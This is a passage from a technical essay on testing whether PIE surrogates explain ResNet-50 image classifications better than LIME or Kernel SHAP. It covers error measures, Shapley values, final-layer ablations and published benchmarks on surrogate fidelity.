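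The KL divergence is unsuitable for evaluating LIME's linear regression. Fitting one least-squares regression per class gives predictions that sum to one, but some may be negative, and the KL divergence requires the logarithm of each prediction, which is undefined for negative numbers. A test can therefore compare LIME and PIE only on their predictions for the explained class and on Shapley values.

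The average error also depends on which masks it covers. Burger's logistic surrogates for the crescents of points were least accurate near the points being explained, but only 4% of the test points were that near, so those errors barely affected the average. With 15 concepts, only 121 of the 32,768 masks hide two concepts or fewer, so a plain average barely reflects the error on nearly complete photographs. Those masks matter much more for Shapley values, which give every set size equal weight. The test should therefore report the error separately for each number of hidden concepts.

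For Shapley values, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use the relative squared error:

$$\frac{\sum_i (\hat{\phi}_i - \phi_i)^2}{\sum_i \phi_i^2}$$

In the beagle example, the equal-weights linear surrogate gives 0.46, 0.26 and 0.06, and the exact values are 0.48, 0.28 and 0.08. The relative error is the sum of the squared differences, 0.0012, divided by the sum of the squared exact values, 0.3152, or about 0.004.

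The test needs this measure as well as fidelity, because surrogates with similar fidelity can give different explanations. Burger fitted LIME surrogates to a random forest trained on census data, then shuffled each column of the sample separately to break the relationships between features. The top-ranked feature changed in 20% of 250 explanations, compared with 8% when Burger only drew a new sample. The average squared error on nearby real records rose only slightly, from 0.00642 to 0.00656.

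### Changing one part at a time

Every version of the surrogate should have the same segments, training masks and fill colour, and the same number of outputs from the target model. In an earlier study, researchers tried to improve LIME for tables of numbers by replacing its sampling method, but they also switched off the step that sorts values into bins. Sokol and colleagues argue that also switching off that step made the two methods incomparable.

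Comparing a linear regression on the probability with a multinomial logistic regression shows what the softmax adds, provided both minimise the same loss. They usually don't, so the test should include a logistic regression that minimises squared error on the probability. Any difference between that model and the linear regression then comes from the softmax rather than the loss.

Measuring how much the final layer contributes requires three versions of PIE. The first keeps ResNet-50's own final layer frozen, the second uses a frozen random layer, and the third starts with that same random layer and trains it along with the front end.

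For the random layer, *QW* is a fairer control than an ordinary random matrix, where *W* is the final layer's matrix and *Q* is a random rotation of the 1,000 logits. The speed of training depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions, and a rotation leaves them unchanged. An ordinary random matrix has different singular values from *W*, so PIE might do worse with it only because the training steps are the wrong size.

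*Q* should also leave a list of 1,000 equal numbers unchanged, because ResNet-50's layer may be unable to raise all the logits by the same amount. A rotation without this property could turn that harmless limit into an inability to change some differences between classes, which would put PIE at an unfair disadvantage.

Shuffling the rows of *W* meets both conditions, and this control destroys the layer's information about which classes are similar. In the earlier example of a single training step, the rows for "beagle" and "basset hound" were similar, and PIE raised the beagle's coefficient by 0.24 and lowered the fire engine's by 0.23. If "basset hound" and "fire engine" swap rows, the same step raises the beagle's coefficient by only 0.08 and lowers the fire engine's by only 0.02, because the beagle's row is now similar to the fire engine's.

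Each of these three versions should have either a linear front end or one with a hidden layer. The version with ResNet-50's own layer and a hidden layer should also learn from feature vectors instead of probabilities. A linear front end does not need to be trained on feature vectors because that would only reproduce an ordinary regression on the log-odds.

Finally, each version needs its own learning rate, weight decay and number of passes. Sun and colleagues' ablation did not give each version its own learning rate. The experimenter can choose these settings by cross-validation, which means dividing the training masks into, say, ten parts, training on nine, measuring the error on the tenth, and repeating until each part has been held out once. The experimenter must not use the test masks to choose the settings.

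### What each hypothesis predicts

The results should appear as curves of error against the number of outputs from the target model. Witter and colleagues plotted from 10 to 640 outputs per feature, which would be 150 to 9,600 for 15 concepts. PIE's curve should start at fewer outputs, perhaps 30, because the frozen layer is most likely to help when there are few masks.

| If this matters most | Expected result |
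|---|---|
| Content of the final layer | PIE with ResNet-50's layer has a lower error than PIE with the random layer at the same number of masks |
| Softmax | A well-trained logistic regression matches PIE, and both beat a linear regression on the probability |
| Interactions between concepts | All versions with a linear front end level off at a similar error, and only those with a hidden layer keep improving |
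| Information in the feature vectors | With a hidden layer, training on feature vectors beats training on probabilities |

More than one of these could be true. For example, the softmax might account for most of PIE's lead over LIME, and a hidden layer might reduce the error further.

If the front end is linear and *W* meets the rank condition, PIE fully trained without weight decay gives the same probabilities as logistic regression. Any gap between ResNet-50's layer and the random one should therefore shrink as the number of masks grows. A large gap that persisted would suggest that one version had not finished training.

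Running the test on ResNet-18 helps check whether it is sensitive enough. ResNet-18 has fewer features than classes, so a random layer of the same shape cannot produce most combinations of logits that the network produces. ResNet-18's own layer should therefore keep an advantage however many masks there are. If the test shows no advantage, it is probably too insensitive to detect a smaller effect in ResNet-50.

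If ResNet-50's layer works better than the random one, PIE could also be tested with the aligned final layer of another ImageNet network. This would show whether PIE needs the target model's own layer or only general knowledge about which classes resemble each other.

The uncertainty in these comparisons should come from differences between photographs. Thousands of masks of the same dog are not thousands of independent tests.

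### Evidence from Shapley benchmarks

Published benchmarks have not included PIE, but they compare linear surrogates with more flexible ones given the same number of model outputs. Witter and colleagues tested several estimators on eight tabular datasets, using 40 model outputs per feature.

| Estimator | How it works | Average relative squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP | Averages changes over random orders, without a surrogate | 0.00148 |
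| Kernel SHAP | Linear surrogate | 0.00088 |
| Leverage SHAP | Linear surrogate with better-chosen masks | 0.00046 |
| Tree MSR | Boosted decision trees plus a correction | 0.00014 |

The trees could represent interactions and had the lowest error, but they did worse than the linear surrogates with fewer outputs. The comparison also favours trees because the target model on the larger datasets was a random forest.

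The correction in Tree MSR would be useful for PIE as well. Shapley values are additive, so if *v* is the target model's output and *f* is the surrogate's,

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f)$$

The method computes the surrogate's Shapley values, then estimates the second term from the surrogate's errors on a sample of masks. For the beagle's head, the linear surrogate gives 0.46 and the exact second term is 0.02, which add up to the correct 0.48. EAC omits the second term, so drawing more samples doesn't remove the error caused by its surrogate. When the second term is included, a less accurate surrogate only makes the estimate noisier.

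The correction should use different masks from those used for training. When Witter and colleagues used the same masks for both, the tree method's error was typically 1.8 times as large, because the trees had fitted those masks too closely. Reusing masks made little difference for linear surrogates.

In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) calculated exact Shapley values for ResNet-18 with 14 superpixels and for vision transformers with 9 or 16 patches, using 30 images in each case. Adding interactions to the linear surrogate, as products of mask entries, made the estimated Shapley values more accurate when there were enough masks to fit the extra terms. With 15 concepts, there are 105 such terms for pairs and 455 for triples.

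Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear surrogate, provably gives exactly the same Shapley values as a surrogate with every pairwise interaction if it samples masks in opposite pairs. Whenever one mask shows only the head, for example, another shows everything except the head.

We can see why using the notation from the bicycle example, where $s_i$ is +1 when concept *i* is visible and −1 when it is hidden. Switching to the opposite mask reverses the sign of every $s_i$ but leaves a product such as $s_1s_2$ unchanged, so the products cancel out when the regression estimates the separate effects. They don't affect the Shapley values either, which is why both wheels had a Shapley value of zero for "unicycle".

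The proposed test should therefore include Kernel SHAP with opposite pairs of masks, a stronger linear baseline than LIME. PIE with a hidden layer would have to outperform it to show that the layer's extra flexibility improves the explanation. The linear surrogate would still predict the network's outputs poorly wherever pairs of features interact, so PIE could match the outputs more closely but estimate Shapley values less accurately.

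### What a close fit can miss

A surrogate that closely matches a network can still be less accurate than the network on the task itself. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a global linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate's R-squared was 0.92 against the network's predictions but 0.67 against the actual costs, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear regression trained directly on the costs.

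If both linear models in the last comparison are least-squares fits to the same data, the difference between them is a linear fit to the network's errors. This means, surprisingly, that a linear model could have partly predicted those errors, and that the surrogate reproduced them. That is a reason not to use true labels to judge whether PIE or LIME approximates ResNet-50 better.

Checking explanations against outside knowledge has a similar drawback. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, compared LIME and four other methods on networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA. For two of the five proteins, all the methods almost completely failed to highlight the known binding sites. The methods may have been wrong, or the networks may have relied on something else, such as the overall mix of DNA letters. Exact Shapley values avoid this ambiguity because they are computed from the network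 being explained.

Two models can also produce similar outputs while relying on different parts of the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* compared 11 language models on yes-or-no reading questions. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation between their log-odds was 0.72, but the squared correlation between the changes caused by removing a sentence was 0.45. Some of the agreement on outputs arose because both models tended to answer correctly. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation between outputs was 0.66 across all questions, but fell to 0.42 and 0.35 when the researchers analyzed questions whose correct answer was yes separately from those whose correct answer was no. Similarly, a PIE surrogate could get a high R-squared by learning that "beagle" becomes more probable as more of the photograph appears, and still be wrong about how much the dog's head adds to that probability.

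A surrogate may also fail on inputs unlike those used to build or test it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to match opening and closing brackets. They then simplified the numbers that determine which earlier brackets a model attends to, keeping as few as four dimensions. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets, but the two often differed on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. Another simplification, which made the model attend to only one bracket at a time, did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets, a difference that did not appear on familiar patterns.

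*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which its internal values varied most, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly. Its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance until they kept at least four directions.

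A researcher could run a similar test with image masks by training the surrogates only on masks that hide 5 to 10 of the 15 concepts, which is 88% of all masks. The surrogates would then predict the network's outputs when at most two concepts are hidden or at most two are visible. These 242 masks are the furthest from the training set, and Sun and colleagues' argument depends on the frozen layer giving the right logits on masks outside that set.
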